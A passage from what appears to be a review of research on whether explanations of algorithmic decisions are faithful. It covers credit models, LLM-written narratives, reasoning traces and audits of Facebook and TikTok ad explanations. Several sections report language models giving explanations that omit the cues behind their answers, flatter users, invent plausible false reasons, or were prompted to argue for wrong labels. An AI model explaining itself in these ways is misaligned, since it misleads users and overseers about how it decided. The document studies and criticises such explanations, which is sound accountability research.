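The results for fairness are much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Participants answered four questions about the model's fairness on a seven-point scale. The amount of detail did not significantly change their ratings of its fairness between genders, overall bias or overall ethics. Only the rating for fairness between races changed significantly, from 3.9 with the least detail to 4.8 in each of the other groups (p = 0.035). If the four questions were independent, at least one would produce a p-value that low by chance about 13% of the time. So the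 extra detail made people rely on a discriminatory model and like its explanation more, but it may not have made them think the model was fairer.

Participants' comments showed the same pattern as the race rating. Of the 28 people given the least detail, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and people given more detail did so less often. Nobody in any group worked out exactly what the model was doing.

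The charts persuaded people without simplifying the model, much as irrelevant neuroscience made bad psychological explanations more satisfying. The simplest explanation would have been the faithful one, that the model fails Black men and passes everyone else. Correll and colleagues didn't test that explanation, so we can't compare its effect with that of the charts. But nearly all the law students who saw race and gender in the bail model's rules rejected that model, so the short, true explanation would probably have persuaded the fewest people.

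A larger set of experiments also found that a busier display can make bias less noticeable. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people explanations of loan decisions. Their biased model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. In one experiment, some people saw a pared-down display of each factor's influence, and others saw a version with additional charts that appeared when they pointed at a factor. The second group perceived less bias (by 0.27 standard deviations) and trusted the model more (by 0.20), although the two groups understood it almost equally well. These effects are small. The researchers had changed both displays from an earlier design, so the additional charts may have obscured the bias or the pared-down display may have exposed it.

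In the same paper, Kaufman and colleagues added explicit figures to a chart that had left people to infer them. Understanding of the biased model rose by 0.68 standard deviations, and people perceived more bias and trusted the model less. When the researchers kept an easily understood display but replaced the biased model with a fairer one, trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations. People's trust therefore depended partly on the model's real fairness when the explanation let them see it. A clear explanation would help a lender with a fair model but reduce trust in a lender with an unfair one.

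### Choosing among defensible explanations

The district model uses only one fact, so anyone who can inspect it can tell which explanation is right. Most lending models combine many facts, and different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. Researchers call this the disagreement problem.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same decision. One described a loan refusal where two methods disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusal.

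The researchers proposed several measures of disagreement. The simplest takes the k most important factors according to each of two explanations, E₁ and E₂, and calculates the share they have in common:

agreement = |top k of E₁ ∩ top k of E₂| / k

How well two explanations of Ana's refusal agree depends on k. The main reason is her short time at her address when she is compared with the pass mark, but her income when she is compared with applicants who only just passed. With k = 1, agreement is therefore 0. With k = 3, counting only her penalties, it is 1, because both lists contain her address, her income and her missed payment. Krishna and colleagues therefore also measured whether the factors came in the same order and pointed in the same direction.

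The researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on several kinds of data. The data had 20 factors for each loan applicant and seven for each criminal defendant, and the methods disagreed more about the applicants. A longer list of factors leaves more room for different rankings. For pictures, however, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their most important features. In a separate survey, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who worked with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

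The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) explains that LIME tests how the result changes near one person's data, whereas SHAP compares that person with a reference population. When factors interact in a complicated model, there is no mathematically unique way to divide responsibility for a refusal among them. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such a decision generally has no single true reason.

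Even one type of explanation can leave a lender with many options. In a German dataset of loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) gives an example from Australian data. According to one method, a refused applicant would have got the loan with a bank account, and according to another, with more investments elsewhere. Both statements can be true, and a lender could defend either.

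Whether this freedom to choose among explanations causes harm depends on what the explainer wants. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer looking for a fault in her own company's model can learn from several explanations and has no reason to prefer a flattering one. But a lender that has refused someone has a reason to choose the defensible explanation that gives the applicant the least to object to. Unless some norm requires otherwise, it can do so without saying anything false about the model.

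Goethals and colleagues describe other interests that could influence the choice of explanation. A company could favour explanations that support its political views or that it can sell advertising beside. For example, it could tell a job applicant that she needed to know the programming language Python and show her an advert for a course. It could also give practical advice, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, to the applicants it wants, while telling others to make unrealistic changes. Every applicant would receive a true explanation, but only some could use it. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show that companies have the opportunity and a motive to do this, but not how often they do.

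Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave the name "fairwashing" to promoting the false impression that a model is fair.

Even when a decision has no single true reason, an explanation of it can be false. The district model would have refused each of the 190 applicants however long their credit histories were, so it would be false to tell them that a longer history would have led to approval. A refused applicant usually can't test this, but someone with access to the model could submit two applications that differ only in the address and see the answer change. Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner with that access should test the decisions directly and ignore the lender's explanations. The lender's choice of explanation therefore matters most to applicants, who have nothing else to rely on and usually can't check it.

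### How an acceptable reason wins acceptance

Legitimacy-laundering means winning acceptance for a decision by giving an acceptable-looking rationale when people would not accept the real grounds. It works because people can confuse a justification, which gives good grounds for a decision, with an explanation, which shows how the decision was made. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that a justification is not enough to show that someone has used power legitimately, because people also need to know what procedures and evidence the decision maker used.

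A short credit history is a reasonable justification for refusing a loan. When the lender gives this reason to someone in the district, she decides that lenders should care about credit histories and accepts the refusal. But she has judged a policy that the lender doesn't have. The refusal now seems more legitimate to her, although the decision and its real grounds haven't changed.

The correlation makes the false reason harder to detect with the checks she can make. The lender refused everyone in her district, and 95% of them, like her, have short credit histories. Of the people it approved, 99% have long ones. Only 20 of the 1,000 applicants have results that contradict the lender's reason. If she compared her case with those of ten other applicants chosen at random, there would be an 82% chance that none of them was among those 20. If the lender had picked a reason without regard to the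 data, this kind of check would expose it much sooner.

Because she accepts the explanation, she works on her credit history instead of contesting the decision, and the lender receives one fewer complaint. Its managers may then sincerely conclude that applicants find the process fair, especially if their developers have told them that the explanation has 98% fidelity.

The law students' answers support one step in this sequence, from seeing acceptable factors to trusting the system that supposedly uses them. People who have lost something might not be as accepting. They have more reason to be suspicious, although they usually can't see the model's rules.

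A true reason can also make an unfair system look fair, and the effect may last longer. The fictional lender that refused Alice hid its bias against women by telling her only about property. If she buys a property and applies again, the lender will approve her, which will seem to confirm that property was the only issue. The 190 people in the district, by contrast, will discover that their longer credit histories made no difference, which will give them grounds to suspect that the lender misled them.

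## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Until now, a lender that wanted to give Ana a selective or false reason needed a rule, a chart or a template to put it in. It can now use a language model, an AI system that generates text, to write her several paragraphs about her case. These are easier to read than a chart of factors, but they can contain errors that the chart doesn't.

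### Narratives, self-explanations and reasoning summaries

A narrative puts into words the numbers that another method has calculated. If Ana's lender used a complex model to refuse her, a language model could turn the SHAP score for each factor in that decision into prose. The scores may misdescribe the lender's model, and the language model may then misstate the scores. Researchers can measure misstatements by comparing the text with the scores. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had another language model extract each claim about the factors, then checked those claims against the scores. They dealt separately with the writing model's added assumptions, since the scores can't confirm or refute them.

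A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own answer. Ana would get one if the lender gave her file to a language model and asked it whether to approve her and why. Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt such accounts. The model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. And language models tend to agree with or flatter their users, which favours reasons users will like.

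Self-explanations are also hard to check, because there is no list of scores to compare them with. Researchers can delete the words that an explanation cites and see whether the answer changes, but some models still label a text as positive or negative after all the words that express a feeling are deleted.

A reasoning trace is text that some models generate before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that models can produce correct answers after traces that mean nothing to a reader, so a trace may not be a record of how the model reached its answer, even if it looks like one. Users often don't see the trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it. A summary can therefore be unfaithful because the trace omits something that influenced the answer, or because the summary omits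 or changes something in the trace.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, describe a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave language models questions containing superficial cues that biased their answers. The models' explanations never mentioned the cues. Later work cited by Palod and colleagues, including a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, found that newer models' reasoning traces are not always faithful either. If Ana's postcode swayed a language model's decision about her loan, she might read a fluent account of her income and payments that didn't mention her postcode.

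### Wrong answers and unfaithful reasons

Most experiments with language models test explanations of wrong answers, which is a different problem from unfaithful explanations. Suppose the lender rejects Ana mainly because its records wrongly show that she has just moved. "Mainly your short time at this address" would be a faithful explanation of a wrong decision, and it would help her get the mistake corrected. If the records are right, the decision follows the lender's rules, but "Mainly your missed payment" would be an unfaithful explanation of it.

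Researchers have a practical reason to study wrong answers, because they know the right answers to exam questions and news quizzes but seldom know how a language model reached its own answer. Readers seldom know this either. Kunz and Kuhlmann had three people rate GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions, and at least two of them agreed that 137 responses contained an explanation. No two raters called the same explanation misleading, but "misleading" meant something like arguing for a wrong answer. An explanation that wasn't misleading in this sense could still have nothing to do with how GPT-4 produced the answer.

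Of the 137 explanations, 86 contained examples or other illustrations. Someone who cuts up a pizza to explain that 12 divided by 4 is 3 may help the listener, but probably didn't work out the answer that way.

A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues varied whether explanations were genuine. According to Palod and colleagues, people rated responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones when they saw each response on its own, as Ana would.

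### How accurately models retell factor scores

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured the faithfulness of narratives about 400 people. They trained models to predict bad credit risk, staff turnover, failure at school and failure in the bar exam. They treated people with unfavourable predictions as if an institution had refused them credit, promotion or a law school place, or sent them to remedial classes. Five language models each received each person's details and the three factors with the largest SHAP scores, and wrote an explanation. The table shows how often the language models correctly stated whether a factor had counted for or against the person, and how often they ranked the factors correctly by importance.

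| Language model | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the errors about direction, the narrative presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. The two least accurate models misdescribed more than half of the helpful factors in this way, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the scores a "plausible falsehood".

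The weaker models' explanations seemed to reflect general expectations instead of the scores. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. A larger share of women than men had one to five years of experience (53% against 26%). Partly as a result, GPT-4o mini correctly described whether the most important factor counted for or against the employee in 37% of women's cases and 70% of men's. Hiding sex and age from the language model would not solve this, because the error came from years of experience.

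Some models invented a reason when none of the main factors supported the decision. In a third of the school cases, all three factors pointed towards passing. Two of the models then presented strengths as risks, for instance by writing "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class. Such errors are particularly bad in these cases, because a student may have good grounds to challenge a decision that the main factors don't support.

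In explanations written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most faithful model, 38% of non-white law school applicants but only 12% of white ones got a disclaimer that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The disclaimer was true, because the prediction model used neither. But the explanations had a word limit, and those with the disclaimer covered 10.7% of the applicant's less important factors, compared with 23.6% for those without it. So non-white applicants more often got a true but less complete explanation. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, the share who got the disclaimer fell to 10%.

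Listing factors in the wrong order can also mislead. GPT-4o mini tended to put a credit applicant's checking account first regardless of its score, presumably because people expect lenders to care about it. A model that did the same could put Ana's missed payment ahead of her address, giving her the misleading explanation again even though the lender had supplied the right numbers.

No applicants read these narratives, so the study can't show whether the errors would have changed what people believed or did. The errors are at least easy to find. The researchers used a language model to extract the claims, and it made no mistakes in 94 of the 100 narratives they checked by hand. A lender could run a similar automated check on every letter before sending it.

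### Stories that convince and inform

Narratives can also help people understand a decision better than charts do. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues asked GPT-4 to turn SHAP scores into plausible, fluent stories of at most eight sentences, each ending with a summary. They chose this format partly because brevity and a summary can make a narrative more persuasive. This resembles what Herman called a persuasive strategy, although the stories still had to use the factors with the highest scores.

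In one survey, 66 lay people found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, describe this result as showing that people found stories more convincing than the original explanations. But the lay people saw no charts, and answered yes or no to whether a story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction.

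A different survey did compare stories with charts. Its 68 participants played bank employees and answered four questions about an AI model's credit assessments. They answered each question twice, for different applicants, once using a story and once using a SHAP chart. The p-values come from one-sided tests.

| Task | Story | Chart | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% | below 0.001 |
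| Say how changing two factors would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% | 0.029 |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% | 0.24 |
| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0.5 |

The same people also preferred the stories, with 79% favouring them for ease and 85% saying they would rather use them. So an explanation can become both more appealing and more informative, and here that happened without making people agree more with the model. The 50-point gap on the summary question probably overstates the stories' advantage, since each story ended with a summary. The question about changing two factors better tests what Ana would need to know, and the gain there was 16 points.

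A story can help readers understand the main factors better and still contain false details. In the example loan story from Martens and colleagues, the applicant lives in his own house, but according to his file he rents. Five of the 36 data scientists they surveyed also objected that the stories contained assumptions that might be wrong. None of the four questions tested whether readers would notice a false detail.

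An experiment with pictures in the same paper suggests that they might not. An image classifier had made mistakes such as labelling a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring the cloud in that photograph changed its answer. The researchers asked 82 people to explain several such mistakes and then compare their explanations with GPT-4's. When GPT-4 had been told which part of the picture mattered, people found its explanations at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. When it had only a description of the picture and had to guess, the figure was 66.8%. Telling GPT-4 what had influenced the classifier therefore made its explanations only slightly more convincing.

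Even the informed explanations went beyond the evidence. GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch, but the blurring test had shown only that the cloud mattered.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared experts' and lay people's opinions of text written by a language model. They took 20 exchanges in which users had asked about an AI model's predictions of credit or diabetes risk. Nine experts and 11 lay people rated the original template replies and new ones from the language model from 1 to 5.

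| Rating | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Lay people: template | Lay people: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |

According to the paper's abstract, lay people judged the language model's replies more accurate than the templates, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). There is better evidence that lay people found the replies more plausible and useful without rating them less accurate. Experts also found them more plausible and useful, but rated them less accurate.

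Replies about SHAP scores had the biggest problems. The researchers had reversed the direction of the SHAP chart to make it easier for lay users, and the language model sometimes read the bars the wrong way round. Experts rated the correctness of these replies at 2.35, compared with 4.55 for the templates. Lay people also tended to rate them lower (3.29 against 3.91, p = 0.09) but still preferred them overall.

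The ratings of correctness are unreliable. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among lay people, even though the researchers counted only the three most consistent raters in each group. Feustel and colleagues also admit that some of the templates were technical and awkwardly written, so better templates might have been more popular.

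### Explanations of wrong answers

Marusich and colleagues tested whether a language model's explanations of its own predictions help people make better decisions. They showed 320 people the details of students or workers and asked whether each student had passed a course or each worker earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three-quarters also saw GPT-4o's explanation, written in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

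The explanations did not significantly change how many decisions people got right (p = 0.44). They did affect how often people followed the prediction, but only the neutral wording significantly increased this compared with showing the prediction alone. People seemed to resist the extremely persuasive version and took longer to respond to it.

In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This would explain why following GPT-4o more often didn't make people more accurate. The increase in reliance contrasts with the result of the credit survey by Martens and colleagues, where stories improved understanding without increasing agreement. This may be because the bank employees in that survey were reading about another model's scores, whereas GPT-4o's explanations supported its own predictions, but the differences in tasks and measures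 could also explain it.

Explanations can do more harm when someone designs them to support a falsehood. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people in the United States to rate their belief in news headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled each one as true or false, and participants could change their rating. Half of the participants also saw an explanation of the label written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the labels were wrong, and in those cases the explanation supported the wrong label.

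A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. People who did well on a test of careful reasoning were not significantly less affected. However, explanations of false headlines were less persuasive when the stated facts didn't logically support the label.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 to 0.40 points. They had not planned this comparison, and deception may not be the cause. If people already leaned towards the right answer, an honest explanation had less room to change their ratings. The paper also mislabels a trivia item. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that black boxes are bright orange as deceptive, but they are orange.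 The figures above are for news headlines, so this error doesn't affect them.

These explanations were false or misleading about the news, but they weren't unfaithful in the sense that matters to Ana. The researchers chose the label and had GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "This is false because", so there was no earlier decision for the explanation to misdescribe. A lender could similarly give a language model the refusal and ask for a persuasive reason without supplying the scores.

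### Arguments on both sides

One possible remedy is to have the language model generate arguments both for and against its answer. Palod and colleagues tested this with five groups of 25 people who had finished high school. Each person judged whether an AI model's answers to eight difficult maths and science problems were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation: an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, the full reasoning trace, or a summary of the trace.

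| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | Not applicable |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

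The paper also reports precision (P), the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall (R), the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures determine the share of wrong answers accepted:

share of wrong answers accepted = R × (1 − P) / P

For arguments on both sides, P is 0.591 and R is 0.677, so the share is 0.677 × 0.409 / 0.591, or 47%. The same calculation gives 53% for the answer alone, 58% for the one-sided argument, 55% for the trace and 52% for the summary. These are within about a percentage point of the figures in the table.

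The paper's results don't fully support its summary. According to the summary, traces and one-sided arguments led people to accept answers whether or not they were correct. Both raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, but the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points, and the trace didn't raise it at all. According to the introduction, both also significantly increased "false trust", which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided argument and 41.9% for the trace.

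People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw two-sided arguments, but the paper also exaggerates how much this format stood out. It calls two-sided arguments the only format with which people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. In the paper's table, reasoning summaries had both effects too. Overall accuracy was also the same with two-sided arguments as with the full trace, at 60.4%.

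Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between any two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance. The idea deserves a larger test, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works.

The ratings in the last column are more troubling. People rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and the reasoning trace least helpful. But a different language model had written the one-sided argument after seeing the answer. The trace may not have been faithful, but the answering model had at least generated it on the way to its answer. Herman's warning about choosing explanations by their ratings applies here too.

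Lenders may also be reluctant to use two-sided explanations, because an argument against Ana's refusal would give her grounds to complain.

### Evidence that readers can check

Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues that used general knowledge questions. It found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its right and its wrong answers. Inconsistencies in the explanations made people rely less on the wrong answers, and so did links to sources.

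Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found a larger effect when notes about sources stated the problem outright. Crowd workers compared pairs of answers, one of which the researchers had made worse by withholding relevant sources or covering only part of the topic. They trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. After truthful notes told them, for instance, that an answer had no traceable source, that number rose to 165. This shows that people will use such information, but in the other 135 comparisons they still did not trust the better answer more. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

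Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI model's chest X-ray findings, 30% of which were wrong. Written explanations led to overreliance, but adding a map of the image areas that had influenced the model reduced it. When a finding was wrong, an explanation containing mostly correct medical information made the clinicians more likely to agree with the model.

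People may judge a language model's answer by the length of its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

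The researchers also measured the model's confidence, using the probability it assigned to its answer. When they reworded explanations of low-confidence answers to express uncertainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A sentence such as "I am not sure" can be a faithful part of an explanation if it matches that probability, but it describes only how confident the model was, not why it chose the answer.

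Ana's list of points is the closest thing she has to a source. If the lender printed it beside the narrative, she could see whether the missed payment described there lost her 5 points or 30. The experiments with sources and charts make this look promising, but their participants were judging answers and X-rays rather than refusals they had received themselves.

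## Audits of explanations that companies already give

Most companies don't give the public anything like Ana's list of points, so outside researchers have had to find other ways to test the explanations people already receive. Some set up a case in which they know the real reason and compare it with the reason the company gives. Others set up a case in which a particular reason can't be true and check whether the company gives it anyway. Both methods have worked on social media, but they are much harder to use on credit refusals, which matter more to the people who receive them.

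### Planted adverts on Facebook

Each advert on Facebook has a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?". Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, tested the explanations it gives. Most gave a single attribute as a reason, for instance that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. This was followed by a warning that there might be other reasons, which mentioned an age range and a place.

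The researchers wrote a browser extension that recorded adverts and their explanations, and 35 people, mostly colleagues and relatives, installed it. They then bought their own adverts, which suggested holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, and aimed them at the same people. Because they had chosen the targeting, they knew what a complete explanation would contain. To get the adverts shown, they usually bid about three times the price Facebook suggested, and 96 of their 135 campaigns reached at least one volunteer. Some campaigns count towards more than one row of the table.

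| What the researchers chose | Campaigns | What the explanation showed |
|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 51 | One of them |
| Three attributes | 28 | One of them |
| Two attributes of the same type, one more common | 23 | The more common one |
| People without a certain attribute | 3 | Nothing about the exclusion |
| An attribute bought from a data broker | 3 | The broker's name, not the attribute |
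| No location | 65 | The user's own location, as a possible reason |

Andreou and colleagues call the last result misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook had only suggested that location might be a reason. They don't think Facebook did this on purpose.

When an advertiser asked for people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation mentioned video games. All 52 explanations that the researchers collected from such campaigns mentioned the more common interest. They regard this as strong evidence of a rule, but not proof.

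A rule like that leaves out the most revealing attribute. Suppose a site has 1,000 users, of whom 900 like films and 10 have shown an interest in debt relief. If the two interests are unrelated, an advertiser that asks for both will reach nine people. Each of them learns that the advertiser wanted people who like films. That is true, but films only narrowed the audience from 1,000 to 900, while debt relief narrowed it from 900 to nine. Someone who thought they saw the advert because they like films would expect other film lovers to see it too, but 891 of the 900 won't. Like "You missed a payment", the explanation is sound but incomplete, because it omits the interest that excluded most people.

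Andreou and colleagues suggest that an advertiser could deliberately keep a sensitive attribute out of Facebook's explanation by adding a very common one, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which applied to 2 billion people. The addition would exclude almost nobody the advertiser wanted to reach. The common attribute would have to be of the same type as the sensitive one, or of a type that Facebook ranked higher, because Facebook seemed to put demographic facts first, then interests, then membership of an advertiser's contact list, and behaviour last. Earlier research had found that people often consider facts about their behaviour more sensitive than demographic ones, so this ranking also tends to leave out what users would most want to know.

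A sample of 35 colleagues and relatives doesn't represent Facebook's users. This matters little for the finding that explanations are incomplete, since one counterexample shows that a company doesn't always give the full reason. It matters more for the ranking of types, parts of which rest on a handful of campaigns. The method also misses people whom an advertiser has excluded, because they never see the advert and so can't press the button for an explanation.

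### Facebook after AI targeting

Facebook has changed how it chooses audiences for adverts since 2018. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) reports that its parent company, Meta, removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024, after legal settlements over discrimination in job and housing adverts and after other public pressure. Meta also introduced Advantage+ audiences, which lets advertisers leave the choice of audience to an AI system that analyses people's browsing and past purchases. Since 2023 the explanations have included an extra section, generated by machine-learning models, on the user's own activity.

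In early 2024, Castleman and Korolova collected 3,868 adverts and their explanations from 201 people. They looked closely at local adverts, such as property listings or adverts with a local phone number, because the user's location or activity should explain why these adverts appeared. In 67% of cases, the explanation contained only generic facts, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. Another 17% mentioned an interest, and 16% mentioned some activity.

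Castleman and Korolova call the generic explanations unfaithful, which may be too harsh. If an estate agent left the audience to Meta's system, "adults in the United States" could accurately describe what the agent chose. But it omits what the system chose, which is why this particular person saw the advert. Castleman and Korolova hadn't bought the adverts, so they couldn't tell which ones had used Advantage+. Andreou and colleagues studied only the advertiser's choices and left the question of how adverts are matched to users for future work. As advertisers make fewer choices, users learn less from an explanation of those choices, and at the extreme the explanation is close to placebic.

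Users could also do little with these explanations. The researchers asked a randomly chosen half of the participants to tell Facebook to show them fewer adverts about parenting or about weight control. This made no significant difference to the share of such adverts they saw, although with at most 22 adverts per person the study could have missed a modest effect. Most of the adverts on these topics that participants saw a week later had only generic explanations, which don't correspond to any setting users can change.

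### A TikTok account that never commented

TikTok has a similar feature, "Why this video", for the videos it recommends. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested it with automated accounts that watched videos according to a script and recorded the reasons TikTok gave. One account had never commented on anything, but for 34% of the videos recommended to it, the explanation included "You commented on similar videos".

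The researchers could tell this was false without knowing anything about TikTok's software, because they knew everything the account had done. When the feature came out, Social Media Today reported that TikTok introduces its list by warning that the reasons "may include" the ones shown. TikTok could use that warning to defend listing a real comment that had no influence on the recommendation, but not a comment that nobody made.

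TikTok's explanations also always included generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". Such a reason can be true without explaining why TikTok chose that video over thousands of other popular ones.

Only an unusual user could have caught the false reason. Someone who often comments on cookery videos would find "You commented on similar videos" plausible under a recipe, and she couldn't tell whether her comments had anything to do with the recommendation. The 34% shows that TikTok gave this reason without checking it against the user's history for at least that account, but it isn't an error rate for TikTok's users in general.

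It may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations and found that results often held only for a short time. TikTok's records of the study's automated accounts, obtained through European data protection law, suggested that TikTok might have ignored the accounts' likes and follows in some scenarios, so automated accounts can give a distorted picture of what real users see. That problem doesn't affect the finding about comments, because an account that never commented has no comments for TikTok to ignore. But the study didn't test the explanations again. A more recent audit of TikTok's mobile app, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), tests controls such as the "Not Interested" button instead.

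Official audits could fill the gap in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to undergo them. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the act also requires platforms to disclose the main factors behind individual adverts. But *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared the auditors' published reports and found that those on Facebook and Instagram had nearly identical methods and conclusions, although the platforms have different users. It also found that the auditors had overlooked how people experience the controls over their recommendations.

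### What users made of the explanations

An audit can prove that a reason is false or uninformative, but finding out whether it misled anyone requires asking the people who received it. The TikTok audit used automated accounts, which can't be misled, and Andreou and colleagues recorded what their volunteers saw but not what they thought of it.

In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people scenarios with explanations in the style of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. People generally found the explanations satisfactory, though many doubted that the platforms fully disclosed how their algorithms worked. Those who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations more favourably, and this knowledge made more difference to the ratings than the platform or the style of explanation.

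Going by the audits, these people were right to be sceptical, but they couldn't tell from general suspicion which reason to doubt. Knowing about algorithms wouldn't help either, since Andreou and colleagues could identify the missing attributes only because they had chosen those attributes themselves. In a better study, researchers would show real users their own explanations, ask what they concluded, and compare the answers with what the platform had done. They could already do part of this by buying adverts and interviewing the people who saw them.

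### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, requires a lender that turns someone down to either send her the reasons or tell her that she has a right to them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that her score was too low or that she did not meet its criteria.

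The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The agency sets no maximum number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary cites no experiment to support this judgement.

The commentary is stricter about accuracy. Reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason even when an applicant may not see how that reason, such as "age of automobile", relates to repaying a loan. A lender that refused people because of their district but told them their credit histories were too short would break this rule, even if its explanation had high fidelity. Ana's lender would also break it if "You missed a payment"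 were the only reason it gave, because that would leave out the factors that counted most.

However, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Ana could guess what that means, but someone who reads "age of automobile" may not know whether the car was too old or too new. The rules therefore require the explanation to be sound but allow it to be very incomplete.

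If the lender used a credit score, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to give the applicant a second list, with up to four factors that lowered the score, or five in some cases. That list doesn't count as the lender's own reasons. An applicant could reasonably confuse the two lists, particularly if her score was low because of old debts but the lender refused her because of her income.

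### Two permitted main reasons for one refusal

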